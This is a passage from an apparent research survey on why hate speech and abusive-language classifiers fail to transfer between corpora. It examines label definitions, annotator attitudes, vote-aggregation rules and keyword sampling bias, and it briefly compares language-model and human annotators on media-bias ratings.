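Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) ran the largest of the early comparisons. They took nine public English corpora and standardized the category names, merging near-synonyms such as "sexism" and "misogyny". They then trained 1,698 binary classifiers: 450 with BERT, 450 with ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT), 450 with fastText (which averages word vectors) and 348 support vector machines.

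To find out what makes a classifier transfer, Fortuna and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each of the 1,698 results from properties of the model and the corpora. A classifier had to do well on its own corpus to do well on others, but that was not enough, as the Waseem row in the table above also shows. The training category, the target category and the share of unfamiliar vocabulary mattered just as much. They could not confirm any effect of class proportions. According to Yin and Zubiaga, BERT and ALBERT generalised best overall, although fastText beat BERT on some pairs.

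Although the random forest analysis covers 1,698 classifiers, they all come from nine corpora, so a property of a whole corpus, such as its platform or its annotators, can take at most nine values. If two such properties usually occur together, the analysis cannot separate their effects.

Classifiers trained on the labels "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" transferred better than those trained on "hate speech". One likely reason is that offensive posts often contain swear words and insults, which signal offence in much the same way in every corpus, whereas hate speech depends on which group is attacked, and corpora cover different groups. Yin and Zubiaga add that people disagree more about what counts as hate speech than about what counts as offensive, and that the narrower classes tend to have few examples.

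Training on a broad label also helps, because most hate speech is also offensive. Swamy and colleagues ran their OLID classifier on Davidson's corpus, where it flagged 84% of the hate speech as offensive. It also flagged 87% of the tweets that Davidson's annotators had labelled offensive but not hateful, which are thirteen times as common as hate speech in that corpus. Only about 6% of the tweets it flagged were hate speech. A broad label is therefore better for training a classifier to find abuse in general, but a moderator looking only for hate speech would get mostly false alarms.

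### Thirteen corpora of tweets

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, removed some of the differences between corpora before comparing them. From 13 corpora, they kept only English tweets, deleted near-duplicates, and converted the labels to hateful or not hateful. One corpus then contained only hateful tweets, so only the other 12 could each train a classifier.

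No corpus was a good training source for all the others, and the best one depended on the language model. The table shows the best single source for each of four models. The mean covers the 11 corpora the classifier had not trained on, and all scores are macro-F1.

| Model | Best source | On its own corpus | Mean on the 11 others | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | MHS | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
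| TimeLMs | AYR | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| RoBERTa | AYR | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| BERT | HTPO | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

MHS gives each text a hate score built from ten questions, AYR extends the Waseem corpus, and HTPO covers hate towards political opponents in the 2020 US election. Models trained on these three corpora transferred best, but still lost 18 to 34 points on average. Larger corpora did not always transfer better. AYR supplied only about 1,150 training tweets, while HatEval and OLID, which transferred less well, each had around 10,000. A shared topic did not guarantee transfer either. BERTweet trained on another corpus of sexist tweets scored 0.87 on that corpus but 0.52 on AYR, which is also mostly about sexism. Training on all the corpora together gave a higher average score than training on any single one.

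The lowest score in every row is on DEAP, a corpus about prejudice against East Asians during the Covid-19 pandemic. Antypas and Camacho-Collados suggest that the other corpora did not cover this subject. That is plausible, since a macro-F1 of 0.10 there means that the classifier missed about nine in ten hateful tweets. But the test set has 746 hateful tweets and only 21 harmless ones, so a classifier that flagged every tweet would score 0.49, higher than any of the four in the table.

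All these corpora contain a far higher share of hate speech than ordinary social media traffic. *HateDay* (2024) tested classifiers on tweets sampled to represent a single day on Twitter, and the classifiers did much worse than on academic corpora across the models, languages and countries studied. The paper measured performance by average precision, which for a classifier that guesses at random equals the share of texts that are hateful. Some of the gap is therefore due to label shift, here the lower share of hateful texts, and the rest is harder to explain.

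### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) trained BERT on Davidson, HatEval or HateXplain and tested it on the other two without adaptation. The table gives the ROC AUC scores.

| Transfer | AUC | Reverse transfer | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson to HatEval | 0.704 | HatEval to Davidson | 0.703 |
| Davidson to HateXplain | 0.690 | HateXplain to Davidson | 0.612 |
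| HatEval to HateXplain | 0.669 | HateXplain to HatEval | 0.655 |

The unadapted BERT classifier averages 0.672, where guessing would give 0.5. After further training on 2,000 labelled target texts, it averages 0.891. Without that training, its advantage over guessing is less than half as large. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because the unadapted classifier ranks the texts poorly.

A large drop in score between corpora can overstate the effect of different labelling schemes. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID and tested it on the English part of MLMA, a hate speech corpus collected by searching for identity terms. Macro-F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431, which they attribute mainly to different annotation standards. Yet models that had also trained on MLMA reached only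 0.51 to 0.54 there, recovering 8 to 11 of the 36 points lost.

Class balance explains much of the rest. Ren and colleagues counted every MLMA tweet as offensive unless its only label was "normal", which made 88% of the test set positive. Macro-F1 gives half its weight to the remaining 12%, so a program that flags every tweet scores 0.47. The OLID classifier scored lower than that, and the models trained on MLMA scored only slightly higher.

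*ToxSyn-PT* (2025) found that models trained on general social media toxicity in Portuguese missed most of the toxicity in texts about minorities, and that a model trained on synthetic Portuguese texts about minorities did badly on social media. But the second model reached an F1 of 0.69 on a translation of ToxiGen, which is also machine-generated and about minorities. This result does not show whether the shared subject or the shared artificial origin helped the model.

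The same doubt applies to *PersonaHate* (2026), which trains classifiers on hate speech that a language model writes in the voices of invented personas. One such classifier had an F1 of 0.71 on HateXplain and 0.90 on HateBenchSet, which, like the training data, was written by a language model.

### Why one direction works better than the other

In the matrix by Swamy and colleagues, a classifier trained on Davidson and tested on Waseem scores 18 points lower than one trained and tested on Waseem. With the two corpora swapped, the gap is 41 points. Swamy and colleagues argue that corpora with more positive examples make better training data, and they cite the earlier matrix by Karan and Šnajder, where two corpora with 57% and 63% positives seemed to transfer best.

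That earlier evidence is weaker than it looks. The corpus with 63% positives contains about 1,000 newspaper comments. On seven of the eight other corpora, the classifier trained on it had an F1 within 0.02 of the score from flagging every text. On Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, for example, it scored 0.178, and flagging everything would score about 0.183. The classifier had almost certainly learned to call nearly everything abusive. The classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments had an F1 of 0.05 on the newspaper comments because it flagged so few of them. Neither classifier was useful on the other's corpus, despite the difference in their scores.

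On Waseem, the Davidson classifier did better than flagging everything, which gives a macro-F1 of only 0.21. But other results are evidence against the share of positives as a general explanation. Waseem, Founta and OLID have similar shares, yet Waseem is by far the worst source. The best sources in the comparison by Antypas and Camacho-Collados had between 12% and 33% hateful tweets, although corpora with 78% and 97% were available. Yin and Zubiaga also describe a study in which the corpora with the fewest abusive posts transferred best.

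Breadth of coverage fits more of the data. Training on many kinds of abuse covers most of what a narrow corpus contains, while training on the narrow corpus leaves out the rest. By the time Swamy and colleagues downloaded the Waseem corpus, so many of its tweets had disappeared from Twitter that only 17 racist ones remained, which left a corpus about sexism. Davidson's corpus is broader, since its positives include anything offensive. Arango and colleagues recorded the errors one would expect from a narrow source. Their models trained on Waseem found only about 13% of HatEval's hateful tweets, but 60% to 69% of the tweets they flagged were hateful.

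The scores from Shubeli and colleagues show the same pattern when adjusted for the difficulty of each target corpus. Unadapted classifiers have almost equal AUCs from Davidson to HatEval and from HatEval to Davidson, but the best adapted classifiers reach 0.97 on Davidson and only 0.87 on HatEval. The unadapted classifier therefore falls short of the best adapted one by 27 points on Davidson and 17 on HatEval. The shortfall is 36 points from HateXplain to Davidson and 21 points from Davidson to HateXplain.

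Davidson again has the broad "hate" label. Under the label mapping that Shubeli and colleagues used, about 70% of its "hate" examples are tweets that most annotators had called merely offensive. They removed posts with that majority label from HateXplain, so a classifier trained on HateXplain had no such examples to learn from. HateXplain transferred worst to Davidson even though it was the largest of the three sources, so the amount of training data cannot explain the result. But the three corpora came from different searches, and a difference in vocabulary could produce the same pattern.

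### Differences that change together

Karan and Šnajder acknowledged in 2018 that their results reflected the combined effect of corpus size and type of abuse. The results in later matrices combine more effects, because the texts, the definition and the class balance all change from one corpus to the next. Studies also differ in how they convert labels to two classes, and three of them used Davidson's corpus in three different ways.

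| Study | Counted as positive | Removed | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | hate speech and offensive tweets | nothing | 77% |
| Antypas and Camacho-Collados | hate speech | offensive tweets | 25% |
| Shubeli and colleagues | hate speech, and offensive tweets that at least one annotator called hate | all other offensive tweets | 53% |

Removing the offensive tweets takes out the cases that are hardest to tell from hate speech. This may be why, outside their own corpus, all four classifiers in the 2023 table scored highest on Davidson, between 0.78 and 0.82. Drops on Davidson are therefore not comparable between papers. The same is true of Waseem, which had 14,949 tweets when Arango and colleagues downloaded it and 11,112 in the copy Swamy and colleagues used.

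A few experiments changed the texts but kept the labelling scheme the same. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, trained classifiers on hate speech about one topic, such as religion or gender, and tested them on another topic within the same corpus. In English, the classifiers performed on average 96% as well as classifiers trained on the target topic, and in Turkish 92% as well. This suggests that a new topic lowers performance only slightly when the labelling scheme stays the same. But the authorship test on the Waseem corpus also kept its scheme, and the reported score fell by about half. The loss from a change in the texts clearly depends on the kind of change, so one cannot simply subtract it from a cross-corpus drop to find the effect of the definition. Measuring that effect requires labels for the same texts under two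 definitions, which none of these experiments had.

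## When the same text gets a different label

Suppose annotators label 1,000 posts under two schemes. They mark 200 posts as hate under the narrow scheme, and those 200 plus another 300 that are merely offensive under the broad one. A classifier that reproduces the broad labels perfectly flags 500 posts, but only 200 of them are hate under the narrow scheme. The table shows this classifier's scores on the narrow labels, and the scores of a perfect narrow-scheme classifier on the broad labels.

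| | Broad classifier, narrow labels | Narrow classifier, broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ROC AUC | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Macro-F1 falls by 33 points even though neither classifier makes a modelling error, and more training data of the same kind would not help. The fall is within the range that Swamy and colleagues measured between real corpora. F1 is the same in both columns because swapping predictions with labels only swaps precision with recall. The 300 errors are false positives for the broad classifier and false negatives for the narrow one.

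The AUC values assume that the classifier gives every flagged post the same score. The broad classifier then ranks each hateful post above the 500 harmless posts and level with the 300 offensive ones. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is (500 + 150)/800 = 0.81. A real classifier gives graded scores, and its AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1, depending on whether it scores hateful posts above offensive ones. If it does, a stricter threshold recovers much of the loss. Otherwise, the user needs new labels, because a label mapping can't split one class into two.

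An F1 of 0.57 is a ceiling only for a classifier that follows the broad scheme exactly. One that missed 100 of the offensive posts would be less accurate under that scheme, but would have a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67 under the narrow one. The ceiling also depends on how much the schemes differ. In Davidson's corpus, where offensive tweets far outnumber hateful ones, a classifier that detected both perfectly would have an F1 of about 0.12 on the hate label alone.

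### Classes that share a name

Real labelling schemes rarely fit neatly inside one another. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares the definitions from six English corpora. The Waseem guideline lists eleven signs of hate speech, including supporting hashtags such as #BanIslam and using a straw man to criticise a minority. Under Davidson's definition, hate speech expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members. A calmly worded tweet that criticises a minority by misrepresenting its views is therefore hate speech under Waseem's guideline, but possibly not under Davidson's definition.

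Fortuna and colleagues measured the distance between classes by averaging the word vectors in each message, averaging the messages in each class, and comparing the class averages. The hate speech class in Davidson's dataset was closest to "identity hate" in Jigsaw's Wikipedia corpus and to hate speech in HatEval, but further from hate speech in Waseem's dataset. Waseem's sexism class was closer to the Wikipedia corpus's general "toxic" class than to the misogyny class of a corpus built to study misogyny. Two umbrella classes, "toxic" in the Wikipedia corpus and "aggression" in TRAC, a corpus of Facebook posts, were not close to each other.

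These distances compare the texts in each class, not the rules used to label them. Two teams with the same definition would still produce distant classes if one collected tweets about immigration and the other collected arguments between Wikipedia editors. The distances do show that a shared name is poor evidence that two classes contain similar text. Labels are also inconsistent within the Wikipedia corpus, where "obscene" and "insult" are supposed to be subtypes of "toxic", but 317 comments labelled obscene and 301 labelled insulting lack the toxic label.

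The same researchers ran Perspective API on each class, mixed with the harmless messages from the same corpus. F1 for hate speech was highest on the Davidson corpus, lower on HatEval and lowest on the Wikipedia corpus, even though Perspective's developers had trained it partly on Wikipedia comments. The researchers conclude that each corpus has "its own flavor of hate speech". That may be true, but hate speech is also rare in the Wikipedia corpus, and that alone lowers F1.

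A confusion matrix is more informative than a single score because it counts how often a classifier mistakes each class for each of the others, which shows the direction of the errors. In *K-HATERS*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) labelled about 192,000 Korean news comments as normal, offensive, mild hate or severe hate. Offensive comments count as hate only if they target a group defined by an attribute such as gender, religion or politics. The researchers then trained a classifier on each of three older Korean corpora, using 8,367 comments from each, and tested all three against the K-HATERS labels.

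| Training corpus | Its main labels | Macro-F1 on K-HATERS | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoLD | offensive or not, plus the target | 0.631 | few systematic errors reported |
| BEEP! | none, offensive, hate | 0.528 | calls offensive comments hate |
| K-MHaS | hate speech or not, plus the target | 0.461 | calls offensive comments normal and misses mild hate |

The KoLD classifier came within 0.04 of one trained on K-HATERS itself. The other two made opposite errors on the same class, as one would expect if the datasets defined "offensive" differently. K-MHaS has no separate offensive class, so a rude comment that attacks no group may well be labelled "not hate speech" there.

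The BEEP! result has another possible explanation. Park and colleagues picked almost half of their comments using a classifier trained on BEEP!, keeping those it scored as likely hateful. A second classifier trained on BEEP! would tend to label these comments as hate too, however the two datasets define it. BEEP! also contains comments on entertainment news, whereas most of K-HATERS comes from political, social and world news.

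### The same articles under 24 definitions

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) kept the articles fixed and changed only the definition of bias. They recruited 354 people in the United States and selected 300 news articles from 39 outlets on the left, centre and right. Each participant read six articles and rated each for linguistic, gender, political and context bias, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the article contains the bias) to 6 (strongly agree). The researchers released the resulting 8,496 ratings as MUDD, the Multi-Definition Bias Detection Dataset.

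For each category, the researchers took three concepts from the literature, wrote a short and a long definition of each, and randomly assigned participants to the definitions. The short definition had one example, and the long one had three and a fuller explanation. One concept of linguistic bias was loaded wording, such as "Police crushed a mob" where a neutral writer would say that police dispersed a crowd. Another was grammar that hides who acted, as in "Disability benefits were cut by 8%". The third was demeaning labels, such as "junkies" for people with an opioid addiction.

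| Category | Three concepts | Variance explained by concept | Agreement within a definition (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | loaded words; hidden agency; demeaning labels | 4.4% | 0.17 |
| Gender | who appears and speaks as an expert; stereotypes; irrelevant personal detail | 1.1% | 0.11 |
| Political | favourable or unfavourable tone; choice of issues; framing of the same facts | 0.3% | 0.56 |
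| Context | missing facts; unequal treatment of sources; gratuitous emotional detail | 0.4% | 0.18 |

The choice of concept mattered most for linguistic bias. The mean rating was 3.77 for loaded words, 3.40 for hidden agency and 2.97 for demeaning labels, and all three differed significantly. For gender bias, the mean was 2.33 under the definition about visibility and 2.02 and 2.03 under the other two. The effects for political and context bias were statistically detectable but very small.

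A gap of 0.80 points can change many labels. The reported effect sizes imply that linguistic ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, about 57% fall on the "agree" side of the scale when the definition is loaded words, and 36% when it is demeaning labels. A researcher who turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels would then get two "linguistic bias" corpora with the same articles but different labels on at least a fifth of them. In all four categories except context bias, articles with middling ratings moved most between definitions.

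Longer definitions raised the ratings for linguistic bias slightly, from 3.24 to 3.50, and had no significant effect on the other three categories. Wessel and colleagues suggest that readers quickly form an idea of the concept and fit further explanation into it. They designed the longer versions to leave the concept unchanged, without borderline cases or counterexamples, so the experiment does not show that detailed instructions are useless.

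People given the same definition often disagreed. The researchers had two to four people rate 15% of the combinations of article, category and definition, and agreement was low, with an overall Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39. Two raters differed by 1.36 points on average, more than the largest gap between concepts. But personal disagreement tends to cancel out over many ratings, while a change of concept shifts the average rating in one direction, so a classifier trained on many examples can learn the effect of the concept much more easily than the differences between individual raters.

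Annotators agreed most about political bias, and the definition had the least effect on their labels, which suggests that American readers already share an idea of what political bias is. Agreement about linguistic bias was low and the definition had the most effect, so a corpus builder has to define the concept and still expect noisy labels.

The size of these effects depends on the choice of concepts. Wessel and colleagues wrote the definitions in each category to be as different as they could justify, so two corpora whose builders drew on the same tradition might differ less. But they tested only three concepts per category, and a wider selection might have shown larger effects.

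### Language models shift further

The researchers gave the same task to four language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions, for 28,800 ratings in total. The table shows the largest gap between the mean ratings for any two concepts. (The human figure for linguistic bias is 0.84 in this comparison, although the reported means differ by 0.80.)

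| Who rated the articles | Linguistic | Gender | Political | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

In 15 of 16 comparisons, changing the definition changed the model's ratings more than people's. The exception is Llama on gender bias, where the model gave nearly every article the lowest rating, leaving no room for a difference. Wessel and colleagues suspect that people fall back on an everyday idea of bias whichever definition they receive, while the models apply the wording more literally. If so, this literal reading would help a user who writes the target definition into a prompt, provided the definition is the right one.

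Language models are also risky substitutes for human annotators. All four models gave lower ratings than people did, with means between 2.09 and 2.45 compared with 3.11. Their stated confidence barely varied, so researchers could not use it to detect when a new definition had changed the ratings. Ratings of individual articles correlated far more strongly between GPT-4o and Claude (0.73 to 0.82) than between models and people (0.26 to 0.51). A researcher who checked one model's labels against the other's could therefore mistake their agreement for accuracy, even where both differed from human judgement. The results apply only to these four models, and newer or larger ones may behave differently.

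### The same definition with different results

MUDD shows that a definition can change ratings, but the researchers did not train classifiers on those ratings. *Harmful Language Datasets* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on a classifier's score. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on the original labels of Davidson, TRAC and the Wikipedia corpus. Crowd workers then relabelled test posts from these corpora under one of five definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, or any of the four. The researchers scored the same predictions against the old and new labels, so any difference in score comes from the labels alone.

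That effect ranged from a 23-point loss of accuracy to a 21-point gain. The gain came when a classifier trained on Davidson's offensive tweets was tested on posts from TRAC. Its accuracy was 0.63 on the original aggression labels and 0.84 on the new labels for any kind of harmful language. One possible reason is that TRAC counts covert aggression, such as insincere politeness, which the classifier and the new annotators may both have labelled as harmless.

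The new hate speech labels in this experiment used Davidson's own definition. A classifier trained on Davidson's hate speech labels had an accuracy of 0.82 on the original labels of Davidson's posts, but only 0.64 on the new ones. It did better on labels for toxicity, a different concept, with an accuracy of 0.75. The same written definition did not reproduce the original labels because the annotators, the examples they saw and the rest of the procedure had changed.

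The samples were small, though. If each score is based on 50 posts, as the description suggests, its margin of error is about 12 points. It is also unclear whether every definition was applied to the same posts, so some of the differences between definitions may be due to differences between the posts.

Even the layout of the annotation screen can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to label 3,000 of Davidson's tweets in one of five layouts, all with the same definitions. Annotators who judged hate speech and offensive language on the same screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who judged a whole batch for hate speech before judging it again for offensive language marked 33.5%. The share of tweets marked offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across the layouts.

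Kern and colleagues trained BERT on the labels from each layout and tested every model on every set of labels. Training and testing on labels from the same layout gave no advantage. The hate speech models also agreed with one another much more (alpha of 0.75 to 0.84) than the annotators' most common answers did across layouts (0.48 to 0.60). Each tweet had only three annotators per layout, so many differences between the sets of labels were probably due to chance, and the models averaged them out.

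A classifier does not necessarily perform worse when it moves between two sets of labels with different shares of positives. That depends on whether the labels differ in a way that can be predicted from the text. In the opening example, all 300 offensive posts change label together, so a classifier can learn either boundary. By contrast, a layout that makes annotators slightly more willing to say yes may leave the order of the posts almost unchanged.

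### Descriptive and prescriptive guidelines

A short definition may do little to restrain annotators' own opinions, which would help explain the Davidson result. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation guideline in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). Under a descriptive guideline, annotators give their own views, so their disagreements are part of the data. Under a prescriptive guideline, they are meant to apply one written view, so disagreement means that an annotator made a mistake or that the guideline has a gap.

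To show the contrast, the researchers had 60 annotators in the UK label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They chose only tweets from Davidson's corpus on which the original annotators had split two to one. The table shows how often two annotators in the same group agreed, along with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement.

| Group of 20 annotators | Agreement | Kappa |
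|---|---|---|
| Asked whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked to apply detailed criteria for hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Asked to apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal opinions. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about, which suggests that annotators with a brief definition mostly use their own judgement. Only the group with detailed criteria came close to applying a common standard. The tweets were unusually contentious, so agreement within all three groups would probably be higher on an ordinary sample.

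This seems to conflict with MUDD, where longer definitions changed little, but those definitions restated one idea with more examples. Detailed criteria can help an annotator decide cases that the idea alone doesn't settle. A corpus builder who wants consistent labels should therefore write rules for difficult cases instead of a longer explanation of the concept.

High agreement among annotators does not make a classifier trained on their labels more accurate on another corpus. Two teams could each reach a kappa of 0.78 with detailed guidelines that give opposite answers about reclaimed slurs, and a classifier trained on one team's labels would then consistently fail on the other's labels for those texts. A developer could find this conflict by reading both sets of guidelines. If both teams had used short definitions instead, the conflict would depend on what the annotators believed, and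 a developer could not find it by reading the guidelines.

Röttger and colleagues placed 11 abuse corpora on this spectrum and judged three to be clearly descriptive and two clearly prescriptive. Founta and OLID lean prescriptive, while Waseem and Davidson, two of the most used corpora in cross-corpus research, fit neither type. Davidson's annotators received a definition, but it depends on the writer's intent, which they had to guess.

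*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech corpora, adds that small, selected groups of annotators suit prescriptive guidelines and that diverse crowds suit descriptive ones. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each text. A developer whose policy lacks one of those guidelines could then find the labels based on it without rereading the whole corpus.

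### Annotators' attitudes

If short definitions leave room for personal judgement, the labels should depend on who the annotators are. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking two groups of American participants to rate how offensive and how racist posts were, without defining either word. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post, as in an ordinary annotation project.

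In the 15-post study, participants rated anti-Black posts as less racist the higher they scored on a questionnaire about racist beliefs (a correlation of −0.57) and the more conservative they were (−0.44). In the larger set of posts, conservative participants rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Replacing a liberal group of annotators with a conservative one would therefore tend to lower the ratings of anti-Black posts and raise those of posts in African American English, and no single change of threshold could correct both.

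A classifier can inherit these attitudes. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of participants who scored low. Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

MUDD appears to contradict these findings. After accounting for the definition, Wessel and colleagues found that the effect of political orientation on bias ratings was within 0.10 points of zero in all four categories. But if that bound applies to each step on their eight-level scale of political orientation, readers at opposite ends could still differ by up to 0.7 points, almost as much as the largest effect of a definition.

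The choice of texts may explain much of the contrast. Sap and colleagues selected posts for anti-Black content, dialect or swearing, and views on these are closely tied to politics. MUDD's articles come from outlets across the political spectrum. If liberal and conservative readers each see more bias in the other side's outlets, the two effects could cancel out in the average. Testing whether the effect of readers' politics depends on the outlet's politics would detect this.

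The instructions differed too. MUDD's participants rated articles against a specific concept, with its definition available on every page, while those in the toxicity studies gave their own reactions. Definitions might reduce the influence of attitudes, but we can't tell from this comparison because the texts, the task and the questions about attitudes also differed. Racist beliefs predicted the ratings of anti-Black posts better than political orientation did, but MUDD measured only political orientation and, with two items, gender attitudes.

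The statistics also exaggerate the contrast, because the correlations in the 15-post study use each participant's average over several posts, which removes much of the noise in individual ratings. The 571-post study modelled single ratings. In that study, racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings for anti-Black posts, but political orientation was not a significant predictor, so the strongest political effect comes from the 15 hand-picked posts.

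*Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*, a pilot study that relabelled a widely used corpus, found no correlation between annotators' attitudes and their sexism labels, though ethnicity appeared to matter. Attitudes can clearly affect toxicity labels, but the size of the effect on an ordinary corpus is uncertain. A direct test would randomly assign annotators of known attitudes to a detailed guideline or to none, and have both groups label the same posts.

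### Five votes, two labels

Dataset builders can cause concept shift through the rule they choose for combining annotators' votes, even when the text, definition and annotators stay the same. Suppose five people judge a post and two call it hateful. The post would be labelled not hateful under a majority rule, but hateful under a rule that requires only one vote.

The difference is greatest for posts that a minority of readers object to. The next table gives the chance that a post labelled by five random annotators gets the hate label, depending on what share of all readers would call it hateful.

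| Readers who find the post hateful | Any vote | Majority | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |

With five annotators, a post that offends one reader in five will usually be labelled hate under the any-vote rule and almost never under the majority rule. With ten annotators, the any-vote rule would label that post as hate 89% of the time. Two corpora can therefore use the same rule and still have different thresholds for hate if they use different numbers of annotators.

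Majority voting also removes minority views systematically. In their larger study, Sap and colleagues collected ratings for each post from two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. If only the two Black participants considered a post racist, a majority vote would label it not racist. A classifier trained on that label could not learn that both raters from the targeted group had considered the post racist.

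A majority vote can correct some mistakes when the guideline is prescriptive, because the outvoted annotators may have misapplied its rules. When the guideline is descriptive, the vote discards opinions that the corpus was supposed to record. Weighting votes by confidence would not clearly improve the labels, since MUDD's more confident annotators gave more extreme ratings but did not agree more closely with one another.

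This cause of concept shift is the easiest to remove if the builders of the source corpus have published the individual votes. A developer can then apply the target corpus's rule for counting votes and retrain the classifier without paying for new labels. However, three votes per text are too few to imitate a corpus with ten annotators, and recounting votes cannot add the opinions of people who did not label the texts.

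## How the choice of texts teaches a classifier the wrong cues

Two teams can use the same guideline, annotator pool and voting rule and still train very different classifiers because they collected different texts. Searching for positive examples creates many patterns that predict the label only in the resulting corpus.

### How a search ties words to labels

As with the Wikipedia comments, a random sample of tweets yields too few positive examples to train on. In *NaijaHate* (2024), annotators labelled 30,000 randomly chosen Nigerian tweets and found about 0.16% hateful. At that rate, corpus builders would have to label more than 600,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones, so they look where they expect abuse.

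A keyword search favours posts about subjects associated with the keywords. If a team searches for a controversy about women in sport, sports vocabulary becomes common in the sexist examples and stays rare in the harmless ones. The search also misses hate that uses other words. In the Nigerian data, hateful tweets were more varied in the random sample than in the training samples. Collecting posts from known offenders fills the hateful examples with those people's style and favourite subjects. Using a single platform limits the harmless examples to what its users normally discuss, and collecting from a single period fills the corpus with names and slogans from that year's news.

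Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, distinguish boosted random sampling from biased sampling. In boosted random sampling, a team takes a random sample and adds texts that are likely to be abusive, as Wulczyn and colleagues did with comments by blocked Wikipedia users. In biased sampling, the team starts by searching for chosen terms, and those terms largely determine the topics in the corpus.

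### From women's football to false alarms

The Waseem corpus came from a search. Many of its tweets discuss women in sport, especially whether they are fit to commentate on football, and these tweets are very often sexist. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the corpus by their pointwise mutual information with the abusive class:

PMI(w) = log [P(abusive | w) / P(abusive)]

The value is zero if tweets containing the word w are abusive as often as other tweets, and it rises as a larger share of the tweets containing w are abusive. The ten words with the highest values in Founta's corpus, which also comes from Twitter, were all swear words, slurs or insults. In Waseem's, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

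About 35% of the Waseem tweets are abusive. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the tweets in that corpus containing "football" are abusive. A classifier with no other evidence about a tweet should then raise its estimated probability of abuse from 35% to 95% if the tweet contains the word. It would usually be right on held-out tweets from the same corpus. Elsewhere on Twitter, most tweets that mention football are not abusive, so relying on the word there would produce many false positives.

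Wiegand and colleagues used a classifier trained on the Waseem corpus to label 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. At least 325 of the 350 tweets it flagged were therefore not abusive.

A classifier that uses this shortcut scores higher on test data from the same corpus. When the researchers removed 25 topic words that had nothing to do with abuse, in-corpus F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76. Other words probably inflated the original score too, since the researchers picked the 25 from only the 100 highest-ranked words.

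Classifiers can also learn to rely on who wrote a tweet, as Arango and colleagues showed by testing models on tweets from users who were not in the training data. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in this corpus. Two other research teams had proposed classifiers that use information about the author, and had tested them only on this corpus.

Wiegand and colleagues also trained the same simple classifier on each of six corpora. The version trained on Waseem's corpus had a macro-F1 between 0.53 and 0.62 on the other five. But the version trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments scored 0.86 on Founta's tweets, close to the 0.87 of the version trained on Founta's own tweets. Both corpora are boosted random samples, but they differ in platform and labelling scheme, so a change in either does not always cause a large drop. About three-quarters of the abusive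 texts in both corpora contain an openly abusive word, compared with 44% in Waseem's, so the good transfer may be due as much to abuse that is easier to detect as to better sampling.

### Harmless comments about editing Wikipedia

The harmless examples in a corpus can also mislead a classifier. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, sorted 160,000 Wikipedia comments with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together. Eleven of the 20 topics concerned Wikipedia itself, such as citations, deleted articles and page formatting. These topics covered 58% of the harmless comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. They covered 21% of the harmless tweets in Founta's dataset.

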